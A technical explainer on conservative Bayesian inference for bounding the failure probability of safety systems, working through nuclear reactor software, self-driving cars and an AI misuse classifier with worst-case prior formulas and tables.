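# Conservative Bayesian inference for AI safeguards: combining operational logs, red-teaming and expert judgement

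## Failure probability, records without failures and prior beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a statistical method for bounding how often a safety system fails. An assessor combines the system's operating record with the few prior beliefs that they can defend, and reports the least favourable conclusion those beliefs allow. Researchers at City University in London developed the method for software that shuts down nuclear reactors, and later worked with colleagues elsewhere to extend it to self-driving cars.

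AI safeguards raise the same problem. Suppose a classifier that blocks requests for help with building a weapon has received five thousand such requests over a year, with no recorded failures. Its developer can defensibly claim to be a certain percentage sure that the chance of failure is below some number. This claim makes use of the year's evidence, which is too weak to show that the classifier never fails.

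The developer can use three kinds of evidence. Operational logs record how the safeguard handled requests from real users. Red-team results come from people or programs that try to make the safeguard fail. Expert judgement is what engineers believe about the safeguard, based on its design, its development and their experience of similar systems. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a log alone.

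### Demands and the chance of failure

A demand is an occasion when the safeguard must act correctly. For a reactor, *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) defines a demand as a set of circumstances, represented by sensor readings, that require a safe shutdown. For the classifier, a demand is a dangerous request. Harmless requests don't count, even if the log contains millions of them.

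The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the unknown chance that the safeguard fails on a demand drawn at random from the operational profile, which is the mix of demands, with their frequencies, that the system receives in real use. The pfd therefore depends on this profile. If a classifier works well in English and poorly in Welsh, its pfd rises when its users switch from English to Welsh.

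A program that fails on one exact input will fail on it every time until somebody fixes the fault. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of a British nuclear safety study group, argue that software failure can still be given a probability, because nobody knows which untried inputs would cause a failure or when one of them will arrive. Engineers also misjudge which inputs are possible. The Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4, and during launch that software met conditions its designers had not planned for.

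An assessor faces two kinds of uncertainty. Even if they knew that the pfd was 1 in 1,000, they could not say whether the next demand would end in failure. Statisticians call this uncertainty about the world aleatory. In practice the assessor doesn't know the pfd either, and uncertainty about the pfd itself is epistemic. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that software engineers had long neglected epistemic uncertainty. More evidence reduces the doubt about the pfd but not the element of chance in the next demand.

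### What a run without failures does to a belief

If the pfd is x, the safeguard handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − x, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. This second probability is the likelihood, the probability of the observed record given a particular value of the pfd. Over many demands, it is much lower for bad safeguards than for good ones. A safeguard with a pfd of 0.01 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of handling 1,000 demands without failing, while one with a pfd of 0.0001 has about a 9 in 10 chance.

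Littlewood and Wright admit that independence is an idealisation, but they defend it for reactors because demands arrive far apart in time and the system probably retains no memory of the last one. The assumption fits less well when a classifier faces one user who rewords the same request fifty times.

Bayes' theorem turns the likelihood into a revised belief. Before looking at the record, the assessor spreads their belief over the possible values of the pfd. This is the prior distribution, with density f(x). After n demands without a failure the density becomes

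f(x | n demands, no failures) = (1 − x)ⁿ f(x) / ∫₀¹ (1 − u)ⁿ f(u) du

which is the posterior distribution. The top line multiplies the belief in each value by the likelihood at that value. The integral underneath only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Littlewood and Wright worked this through for an assessor with a uniform prior, one that treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The posterior probability that the pfd is no more than a required bound p then comes to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. Set p at 0.001 and ask for 99%, and the smallest n that will do is 4,602. The classical calculation uses no prior. It demands that a system with a pfd of exactly 0.001 have at most a 1% chance of passing the test, so that 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, and this gives 4,603. The gap of one demand is general, and it matters so little that Bishop and colleagues simply give 4,602 as the number of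 failure-free demands for 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.001. (One failure along the way would raise the total, under the uniform prior, to 6,635.)

The figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that each demand is as likely to appear in testing as in real use. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, stress that a plant simulator must match the distribution of the plant's inputs as well as produce inputs that could occur. The second is a perfect oracle, which means that whoever or whatever judges the outcome of a demand reports a failure if and only if one occurred. This is a strong assumption for a classifier, since a user who has just obtained dangerous instructions has no reason to tell anyone.

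The figures 4,602 and 4,603 are nearly equal but mean different things. Classical confidence describes the test and doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true failure rate were worse than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be 5% at most. A posterior probability of 95% describes the failure rate. It means that, given the prior and the record, the assessor believes there is a 5% chance that the rate is worse than the bound. Anyone who reads the classical figure as a posterior probability is assuming a prior without realising it.

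An invented example shows how much classical confidence and posterior probability can differ. An assessor is sure that the pfd is either 0.0001 or slightly above 0.001, and then sees 4,602 demands without a failure. That record is about 63 times as probable under the lower value as under the higher one. If the assessor started at even odds, the posterior probability of the lower value is 98%. If they initially gave it a probability of 1%, the posterior is 39%. The classical confidence that the pfd is no higher than 0.001 is 99% in both cases.

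The uniform prior has this problem too, even though it is supposed to be "ignorant". Before any testing, it assigns 99.9% probability to a pfd above 0.001, which is a strong assumption about a carefully engineered system.

When a system has passed and an assessor is 99% sure that its pfd is below 0.001, the remaining 1% of belief may lie anywhere between 0.001 and 1. Littlewood and Wright therefore call it "dangerously misleading" to treat the pfd as if it were simply 0.001. Decision-makers often want the probability of failure on the next demand, which combines both layers of uncertainty. This probability equals the average of the pfd over the assessor's whole distribution, ∫ x f(x) dx, so it depends on how the last 1% is distributed, which the 99% claim does not specify.

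### Why testing runs out

The number of failure-free demands needed to support a bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is inversely proportional to that bound. The 1998 study group put the number at about 4,600 for a pfd of 10⁻³ and 46,000 for 10⁻⁴, both at 99% confidence. When each demand takes minutes on a simulator, they thought demonstrating 10⁻⁴ might just be feasible, but a pfd orders of magnitude lower would be out of reach.

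Some industries require much more than that. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years. A single failure is also far too little data for a good estimate. To shorten the testing, Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating the improvement in reliability as bugs are removed one by one. For one program with published failure data, finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach the target would have taken about 340,000 years.

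Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a month in service, but testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, sixteen days of testing could reach the same level. They set such systems aside because flight software does not work this way. A classifier is closer to the exception, since testers can send it prompts far faster than dangerous requests arrive. The benefit is limited, however. Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but point out that it is then uncertain whether the test harness and the oracle are trustworthy.

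Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had reached the infeasibility result from the Bayesian side in the same year as the NASA paper. An observer with no prior belief who has watched a system run for some number of hours without failure can give it only a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failure. To expect a median of a billion hours before the first failure, the observer must therefore see a billion hours without failure. Strong prior beliefs can reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on those beliefs. In one of their examples, to expect a median of a million hours after a thousand-hour test, the observer essentially has to believe in the million before the test begins.

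Littlewood and Strigini reviewed possible sources of such beliefs and found each one useful but weak. One source is a good development process. If n earlier products of the same process all met their targets, and we start from ignorance about the process, the chance that the next product will do so is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target, even if it really resembles the old ones. Mathematical proofs of correctness can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence, though in their view not dramatically.

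The limit on what anybody can claim varies with the system and with the evidence that people can collect about it. Later writers often cited the 1993 paper for a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but its authors have since denied setting one. Demanding claims still need evidence from outside the test, and somebody has to decide how much weight that evidence deserves.

### Sizewell B

British regulators had to make that decision in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The reactor's primary protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. According to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

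The original requirement for the primary system was a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴. There was plenty of evidence, but none of it directly gave a pfd. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that the analysis of the program code was the largest of its type that had been attempted, but that some of the more complex parts of the code could not be analysed. The testing was intensive, but the tests did not statistically represent operational demands, so they could not be used in a calculation like the one for 4,602 demands. Experts weighed all this evidence informally and could not agree that it supported 10⁻⁴ with enough confidence.

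A review of the safety case for the whole plant found that the requirement for the primary system could be relaxed to 10⁻³, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the secondary system. The regulators accepted the primary system on the revised figure. Statistically representative testing took place only after licensing. Bishop and colleagues report that it supported 10⁻³ at a high level of confidence, but accounts of its size differ. Littlewood and Wright describe a requirement of 5,000 demands, while Littlewood appears to put the test at 46,000.

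The engineering judgement may well have been sound, but nobody could say how confident the assessors had been in 10⁻³, how confident the regulator needed to be, or how far confidence in 10⁻⁴ had fallen short. As Bishop and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument at one stage seems to have been roughly that reasonable confidence in a pfd below 10⁻⁴ justified claiming the more cautious 10⁻³ and treating that as the true value. Nobody had worked out how much doubt a margin of a factor of ten could allow for.

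The 1998 study group, which Littlewood chaired, came out of the same experience. It recommended that regulators' guidance formally recognise the level of confidence in a risk assessment. Someone in its discussions proposed that assessors should be as confident as reasonably practicable, as a companion to the British rule that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". By 2011 regulators had still not taken up the idea of formally demonstrating confidence.

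That year Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood, Povyakalo and Wright published a paper on whether the factor-of-ten argument could ever be justified. A full Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible pfd, and experts struggle to supply even one or two. The common advice is to fill in the rest with a standard mathematical function. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, objects that engineers who do this are pretending to know more than they do. Zhao and colleagues add that this is most harmful when the record contains few or no failures, because there is then too little data to correct the prior.

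The 2011 paper uses only what the expert can state, which may be a single belief such as "I am 99% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁵". This is a partial prior, because infinitely many distributions satisfy it. From these, the paper looks for the one that makes the expected pfd as high as possible. The informal argument still holds in this form, but the paper warns that its conservatism can be "very unforgiving" until the expert's belief is combined with a long record without failures.

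## The mathematics of the worst-case prior

Many priors can satisfy a partial prior, and CBI chooses among them by solving an optimisation problem. The assessor specifies the quantity on which the decision depends, then searches for the prior that gives the worst value of that quantity after Bayesian updating on the record. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the result as the worst support that these priors can give to a reliability claim.

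The simplest useful partial prior contains two numbers, the engineering target ε and the prior confidence θ that the system meets it:

P(pfd ≤ ε) = θ

Bishop and colleagues make the same statement with y for ε and 1 − x for θ. The assessor doesn't say how their belief is distributed below ε, or how the remaining 1 − θ is distributed above it. The worst case is the least favourable choice of both distributions.

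### The bound before any operation

Suppose the system has never run, and the quantity of interest is the expected pfd, which is also the probability that the next demand ends in failure. The assessor has an amount of belief θ somewhere between 0 and ε, and an amount 1 − θ somewhere between ε and 1. Sliding any of this belief to the right raises the average. The worst prior therefore piles θ at ε and 1 − θ at 1, the right-hand ends of the two intervals, and this gives

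expected pfd ≤ (1 − θ) + θε

The bound is valid but nearly useless, because in the worst case a system that misses its target fails every time. An expert who is 99% confident in a target of 10⁻⁵ gets a bound of 0.01001, almost all of which comes from the 1% of doubt. Under the informal argument from the nuclear industry, the same expert could have claimed 10⁻³, which is ten times lower. To get an expected pfd of 10⁻³ from this formula, an expert with a target of 10⁻⁴ needs to be about 99.91% confident that the system meets it. A more ambitious target hardly helps, because the bound can never be smaller than 1 − θ.

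### Adding a record without failures

One success shows that the system does not fail every time. If the assessor left their doubt at a pfd of 1, the first success would reduce that doubt to zero and the expected pfd to ε. The most conservative prior for an untested system therefore becomes far too lenient as soon as there is any record, and the assessor has to search for the worst-case prior again with the record included.

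Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst prior still has only two points. It puts θ at ε, as before, and 1 − θ at a new point z. After n demands without a failure the expected pfd is then

[θε(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − z)ⁿ]

with z set to whatever value makes this largest.

The proof rewrites the expected pfd as 1 minus a ratio, whose numerator is the average of (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹ over the prior and whose denominator is the average of (1 − x)ⁿ. It then concentrates the prior's probability in each of the two intervals at a single point, chosen to leave the numerator unchanged. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, guarantees that the denominator does not shrink, so the ratio does not grow and the expected pfd does not fall. Since this holds for any prior, only two-point priors need to be searched to find the worst case.

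The lower point goes to ε for two reasons. Moving it to the right makes that value of the pfd worse, and it also makes the record less probable there, which shifts posterior belief towards the worse point z. For z, the two effects oppose each other. A z close to 1 would be very bad, but a long run of successes makes it implausible. A z close to ε is plausible but only slightly worse than ε. The most damaging z is one at which about one failure would have been expected by now, although none has occurred. With ε = 0.0005 and θ = 0.99, z is about 0.5 after one demand, 0.02 after fifty and 0.0015 after a thousand. As n grows, only values close to ε remain plausible, so z approaches ε.

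Bishop and colleagues worked out the worst-case expected pfd for a target of 0.0005:

| Demands without failure | θ = 0.99 | θ = 0.95 | θ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010495 | 0.050475 | 0.10045 |
| 1 | 0.003011 | 0.013316 | 0.026821 |
| 10 | 0.000852 | 0.002307 | 0.004235 |
| 50 | 0.000573 | 0.000876 | 0.001278 |
| 100 | 0.000537 | 0.000689 | 0.000891 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 | 0.000519 | 0.000539 |

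Fifty demands without a failure cut the figure for the most confident expert by a factor of 18. They did so by ruling out a disastrously bad system, a possibility that supplied nearly all of the original 0.010495. They did very little to show that the pfd is near 0.0005, since a system with a pfd of 0.01 would pass the same test three times out of five. The support for a pfd near 0.0005 comes from the expert's 99% confidence.

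The informal nuclear argument is also stronger than it first looked. With 99% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵, the formula gives an expected pfd below 10⁻³ after only four demands without a failure, though that confidence would itself need to be justified.

The assessor does not have to believe that the pfd can take only two values. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the constraints express the assessor's actual beliefs, while the two-point prior is a deliberately pessimistic interpretation of them. The worst-case prior may even violate a constraint slightly, for instance by placing probability exactly on a boundary that belongs to the neighbouring interval. It is then the limit of priors that satisfy the constraints, and these can give results arbitrarily close to its own.

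### Allowing for a system with no faults

The expected pfd in the table never falls below 0.0005, however long the record. The worst-case prior puts all the belief in values up to ε on ε itself, so a longer record cannot shift belief to smaller values. Most experts would find this too harsh after a million flawless demands. Bishop and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this limit.

The expert could also state a lower confidence that the system meets a second target, smaller than ε. The worst-case figure would then approach the smaller target as the record grew. But the expert would have to estimate a probability in the extreme tail of a distribution, and people judge such probabilities badly.

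The alternative is to give a probability α that the system has no faults, and hence a pfd of exactly zero. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find this more natural. An expert who has seen a simple design and its formal verification might well say there's a chance that it is completely correct. It is much stranger to say that a system is too complex to be correct but that its pfd is probably below some tiny number.

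The expert's confidence in ε is still θ, but α of it now sits at zero and only θ − α sits at ε. Before any operation this barely matters, because the bound falls only by αε. After n demands without failure the worst-case expected pfd becomes

[(θ − α)ε(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [α + (θ − α)(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − z)ⁿ]

A faultless system is certain to pass every demand, so the α term in the denominator stays constant while every other term shrinks as n grows. The posterior probability that the system has no faults, which is α divided by that denominator, therefore approaches 1, and the expected pfd approaches zero instead of stopping at ε. This happens for any α above zero, though a small α needs a very long record.

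With ε = 0.0005, θ = 0.99 and fifty failure-free demands, the worst-case expected probability of failure on demand drops from 0.000573 with no belief in faultlessness (α = 0) to 0.000521 for α = 0.1, 0.000318 for α = 0.5 and 0.000118 for α = 0.9. After a thousand failure-free demands, it falls to 0.000032 for α = 0.9, less than a tenth of the original target.

All of these experts made the same statement about ε. They differ only in how much of their 99% they assigned to a pfd of zero, and a short record can't be used to determine whether they were right to do so. After a hundred successes, an expert's initial α of 0.5 rises only to 0.516. Their expected pfd is about half that of a colleague who didn't mention faultlessness, but almost all of that reduction comes from the prior. The benefit therefore depends on what evidence can justify α, which is a question about expert judgement.

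### Confidence in a required bound

Regulators often set a required bound p and ask how confident the assessor is that the pfd does not exceed it. This needs a different optimisation, which minimises the posterior probability P(pfd ≤ p). Zhao, Robu and colleagues published the solution for self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), and Zhao and colleagues expanded on it in 2020.

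We assume p is larger than ε, so the claim is more modest than the engineering target. The posterior odds on the claim are the total belief at or below p, weighted by the likelihood (1 − x)ⁿ, divided by the total belief above p, weighted the same way. The likelihood falls as x rises. An unfavourable prior has to make the numerator small and the denominator large.

- An amount θ of belief must lie at or below ε, where it supports the claim. It counts for least at ε itself, where its weight is θ(1 − ε)ⁿ.
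- The other 1 − θ may lie anywhere above ε. Any of it that falls between ε and p helps the claim, so the worst prior puts none there.
- Beyond p, belief does the most damage where the record leaves it most credible. That is immediately above p, with weight (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ.

Dividing one weight by the other gives

posterior odds that pfd ≤ p = [θ/(1 − θ)] × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]ⁿ

and the confidence is the odds divided by one plus the odds. The published proof follows the same path more formally. It first shows that three points can reproduce the answer of any prior, then that emptying the middle point always lowers the confidence, and finally where the remaining two points should go.

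The first bracket in the formula is the assessor's odds on the target before seeing the record. The second is the factor by which the record multiplies those odds, roughly e raised to the power n(p − ε). For a target ε of 0.0001 and a required bound p of 0.001, it takes about 2,560 demands without a failure to multiply the odds by ten.

The hypothetical assessor who thought the pfd was either 0.0001 or slightly above 0.001 held exactly this worst-case prior. Starting from even odds, that assessor became 98% confident in the lower value after 4,602 successes. So anyone who starts out 50% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0001, and who accepts the model of independent demands, can be at least 98% confident after the same record that it is at most 0.001, whatever the exact shape of their prior.

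The gap between ε and p matters as much as the length of the record. As p approaches ε, the second bracket approaches 1, and a record of any fixed length adds almost nothing to θ. If p is below ε, the worst-case confidence is zero, because the assessor never said that any of their belief lay below p. Zhao and colleagues defend this result as consistent, because no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the target unless the assessor has grounds for some further prior belief about it.

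Confidence in a bound above ε can come arbitrarily close to 100%, although the expected pfd cannot fall below ε. When there are no failures, the floor p_l does not affect the result, because the worst-case prior moves all belief below ε up to ε. The floor matters when failures have occurred, a case the full theorem also covers.

### Predicting future operation

An operator may care less about the pfd than about getting through the next m demands without a failure. If the pfd is x, the probability of doing so is (1 − x)ᵐ. The assessor looks for the smallest posterior mean of this probability that their partial prior allows.

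Salako and Muhammad solved this problem in November 2025 for a partial prior with any number of intervals, each carrying a stated probability. If the record contains no failures, the solution turns on a single value of the pfd, which they call y*. In every interval, the worst prior places the belief at the point nearest to y*. Intervals to the left of it have their belief at the right-hand end, intervals to the right have it at the left-hand end, and the interval that contains y* has its belief at y* exactly. The value itself comes from the condition

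worst-case probability of m more successes = (1 − y*)ᵐ × (n + m)/n

in which both sides depend on y*. A computer can solve it by repeated approximation, and in all the cases they checked the process converged quickly. They also prove a version for records with failures, in which one point attracts belief and another repels it.

With only ε and θ stated, the worst prior puts probability θ at ε and 1 − θ at y*. Setting m to 1 reproduces the 2011 result, because the probability that the next demand succeeds is 1 minus the expected pfd.

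If the prior puts no probability on failure rates below ε, the predicted probability of m further successes can't exceed (1 − ε)ᵐ. An assessor whose only stated belief concerns a target of 0.0001 can therefore never claim more than a 90.5% chance that the next thousand demands will all succeed, whatever the record. Including a prior probability α that the system is faultless removes this limit, but for a fixed record the prediction still falls as m increases, towards the smallest posterior probability of faultlessness.

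Strigini and Povyakalo's earlier paper, *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, treats the case where the assessor states only α. The worst-case probability that the system will survive as many demands again as it has already survived is 83% for α = 0.5 and 97% for α = 0.9, whether the record is fifty demands or fifty thousand. An observer with no prior belief could give only 50:50 odds. But when m, the number of future demands, becomes very large compared with the record, the worst-case probability falls to α, which is what it would be with no operating record.

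Salako and Muhammad also measured how many more successes are needed when an assessor states only part of a prior. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 successes give a 99.01% probability of 46 more. They kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three intervals, with boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and used the worst-case prior consistent with them. The same conclusion then required 46,861 successes. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the shape of the uniform prior within those intervals, which few people who use it would think to defend. As the assessor specifies more and narrower intervals, the CBI answer converges to the ordinary Bayesian one.

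### Why the worst case depends on the question

Zhao and colleagues warn that no prior is worst for every question, and that errors from reusing one question's worst-case prior for another are always towards optimism. The worst-case prior for a question gives the least favourable answer by definition, so a prior borrowed from another question can only match that answer or give a more favourable one.

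They plot the mistake for fatality rates of self-driving cars. Their formulas, together with Salako and Muhammad's, show the same pattern for a system that operates on demand. Let ε be 0.0001 and θ be 0.9, and suppose the system has handled 100 demands without a failure. Each row of the table uses the worst-case prior for one question, and the columns give the answers to all three questions under that prior.

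| Prior built for | Where it puts the 10% of doubt | Expected pfd | Confidence that pfd ≤ 0.001 | Chance of 1,000 more successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pfd | 0.0104 | **0.00049** | 96.2% | 87.0% |
| Confidence in 0.001 | just above 0.001 | 0.00018 | **90.8%** | 85.5% |
| 1,000 more successes | 0.0026 | 0.00030 | 92.0% | **83.9%** |

The figures in bold are the worst cases. An assessor who used the worst-case prior for the expected pfd to judge the bound of 0.001 would report a doubt of under 4% when the correct figure is over 9%. Using the prior built for the bound to judge the expected pfd would make it look nearly three times better than the evidence can guarantee. With no record, this second error is much larger, as the borrowed prior gives an expected pfd of 0.00019 when the true worst case is 0.10009.

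More data does not fix the problem and can make it worse. After 2,000 successes, the worst prior for the expected pfd places its doubt at about 0.0006. This leaves no probability above 0.001, so an assessor who reused this prior to calculate confidence in the 0.001 bound would get 100%. The correct worst-case confidence is 98.2%.

Bishop and colleagues caution against a related shortcut that errs in the opposite direction. It treats the worst-case expected pfd as the true value and raises 1 minus that value to the power m to get the probability of m future successes. In the example, this gives a 61% probability that the next thousand demands all succeed, when the actual worst case is 83.9%. By Jensen's inequality again, the average of (1 − x)ᵐ is never smaller than the m-th power of the average of 1 − x, so the shortcut is always safe. But it is needlessly pessimistic and could lead somebody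 to reject a system that the evidence supports.

An assessor has to choose which quantity to assess before doing the optimisation, so a safety case that quotes an expected pfd, a confidence level and a forecast for the coming year needs three separate calculations. Salako and Muhammad say that conservatism is "relative, not absolute", and that it is relative to the observations, the justified beliefs and the statistical model, among other things.

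### CBI and robust Bayesian analysis

Statisticians worked with sets of priors long before anyone applied the idea to reactor software. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Bose's *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors* describes the usual procedure, in which the analyst replaces the single prior with a class of priors that reflects the uncertainty in obtaining it, then examines the range of posterior answers across the class. If the range is small, the conclusion is robust. Owhadi and Scovel's *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015) similarly describes the classical version, in which the analyst holds the data fixed and computes the tightest possible bounds on the posterior value.

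CBI solves one half of that problem. In the example with 100 demands, the expected pfd ranges from 0 to 0.00049, depending on which permitted prior one picks. The lower end comes from a prior with 90% of its belief at a pfd of 0 and 10% at a pfd of 1. The first success rules out a pfd of 1, leaving all the belief at 0. An analyst using robust Bayesian methods would report both ends and call the answer sensitive to the prior. An assessor using CBI checks only whether 0.00049 is good enough. If it is, the width of the range doesn't matter for the decision.

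Salako and Muhammad connect this to a known decision rule, conditional Γ-maximin, where Γ is the class of priors. Under this rule, the assessor finds the worst posterior expected value of each action and chooses the action whose worst value is highest. The value of accepting the system is its probability of handling m future demands, and the value of rejecting it is the smallest such probability that the assessor would tolerate. The assessor therefore accepts the system only when its worst-case probability exceeds the smallest tolerable one.

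The class of priors can also be defined differently. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* describes a popular class in which the analyst starts from a complete base prior and mixes in a fixed proportion of other distributions, with the proportion representing the assessed error in the base. This suits someone who has a complete prior but only partly trusts it, whereas CBI's statements about intervals suit an engineer who has no complete prior and can defend perhaps one or two points on one.

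Robust Bayesian analysis can vary the likelihood as well as the prior. The results for ε and θ hold the likelihood fixed at (1 − x)ⁿ, so they are conservative only if demands are independent and share the same pfd. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends CBI to tests whose outcomes may be correlated. Salako and Muhammad report that this line of work found that even small departures from independence can change the conservative answer significantly.

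## Measuring how much of a conclusion the prior supplies

CBI protects an assessor from unjustified assumptions about the shape of a prior, but it accepts the assessor's values of ε and θ as given. If θ is too high, the worst-case answer will be too optimistic. Readers of a CBI result therefore need to know how much the conclusion would change if θ were different. The best-known example concerns self-driving cars.

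### One car, several answers

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so the required bound is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. The classical calculation treats each mile as a demand and each death as a failure. It gives a minimum of 275 million miles for 95% confidence, which is enough only if nobody dies along the way. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

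Zhao and colleagues applied CBI to the same case. Their hypothetical manufacturer aims for a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, so ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the manufacturer is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets this target, it needs 69 million fatality-free miles to reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If it is only 10% confident, it needs 476 million. The sevenfold difference comes entirely from θ, the manufacturer's prior confidence.

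Zhao and colleagues don't break these figures down further, but their formula makes it easy to do. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. A θ of 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1, so the record only has to multiply the odds by 2.1. A θ of 0.1 gives odds of 1 to 9, so the record has to multiply them by 171.

The table repeats the calculation for a safeguard with a target of 0.0001 and a required bound of 0.001, where the amounts of testing are feasible.

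| Prior confidence θ | Prior odds | Factor needed from the record | Miles without a death | Demands without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 171 | 476 million | 5,710 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 19 | 273 million | 3,270 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.1 | 69 million | 830 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Classical method | none | none | 275 million | 2,995 |

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the two contributions can be compared, for example by counting doublings of the odds. Going from even odds to 19 to 1 takes about 4.25 doublings. With θ at 0.9, the prior supplies 3.17 of them and the driving record supplies 1.08, so about three quarters of the conclusion comes from the prior. With θ at 0.1, the assessor starts 3.17 doublings below even odds, and the record has to supply 7.42.

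These shares depend only on θ and the confidence required, so they are the same for cars and safeguards. The gap between ε and p determines how much evidence each doubling takes. For the car it is about 64 million miles, and for the safeguard about 770 demands. Zhao and colleagues point out that CBI always requires more evidence than the classical method when p is close enough to ε. When θ is 0.9, this happens if p exceeds ε by less than about a third.

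When θ is 0.95, the prior alone is enough to reach 95% confidence, without any operating record. A manufacturer that is 95% sure its car is a hundred times safer than human drivers must be at least 95% sure that it is no more dangerous than they are. The logic is valid, but someone who reads only "95% confidence, conservatively assessed" can't tell whether the manufacturer tested the car for years or never tested it at all.

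For the car, a θ of one half gives almost the same mileage as the classical method. Someone who misreads the classical 95% as a posterior probability therefore reasons much like a CBI assessor who started at even odds. Even odds are a substantial assumption here, because they give an untested car a 50% chance of being a hundred times safer than a human driver. Counting doublings from even odds gives this assumption zero weight, so the count can understate the prior's contribution.

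### Assumptions outside θ

No record can support a bound below ε unless the assessor states a further belief. For example, an assessor who is 90% confident in a target of 0.0001 cannot claim a bound of 0.00005 on that belief alone, however many failure-free demands are observed. If they are also 50% confident that the pfd is at most 0.00001, about 68,000 failure-free demands will give 95% confidence in 0.00005. A reviewer should examine this added belief as closely as θ, because the claim depends on it.

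Assessors who avoid stating beliefs often use a conventional prior, which has its own assumptions. Zhao and colleagues compare CBI with the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, which regulatory guidance also suggests. The Jeffreys prior concentrates belief near 0 and near 1. Both priors assign a 50% probability to the car killing someone in more than half of the miles it drives, which nobody believes about a vehicle ready for road testing.

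The two priors also differ from each other. For the safeguard, the uniform prior gives a 0.1% chance that the pfd is at most 0.001, while the Jeffreys prior gives 2%. Reaching 95% confidence in that bound takes 2,994 failure-free demands under the uniform prior and about 1,920 under the Jeffreys prior. An assessor who considers both "uninformative" can therefore cut the required testing by about a third by switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior.

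The uniform prior can start at 0.1% and reach 95% after only 2,994 demands because the record multiplies the odds by about 19,000. Under the worst-case prior, the same record multiplies them by only 15. The two priors distribute the probability of a pfd above 0.001 differently. The uniform prior spreads it mostly over very unreliable safeguards, which a short clean record easily rules out. For example, a safeguard with a pfd of 0.1 has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting through a hundred demands without failing. The worst-case prior puts all of it just above 0.001, where a clean record reduces it least.

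Discarding the shape of the uniform prior sharply increases the number of demands needed, as in Salako and Muhammad's comparison. If the assessor keeps only the prior's 0.01% probability that the target of 0.0001 is met, CBI requires about 13,500 demands instead of 2,994.

### Checking how much the prior matters

CBI already searches over the shape of the prior, but the assessor still has to vary θ and ε over the values that reasonable people might hold. With a single target and no failures, it's simplest to work backwards from the conclusion to the smallest θ that supports it.

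The table shows the smallest θ that gives 95% confidence in each of three bounds for the classifier with five thousand dangerous requests and no recorded failures, with its target set at 0.0001. These values hold if the record is accurate and the requests are independent.

| Required bound | Factor by which the record multiplies the odds | Smallest θ that gives 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90 | 17% |
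| 0.0005 | 7.4 | 72% |
| 0.0002 | 1.6 | 92% |

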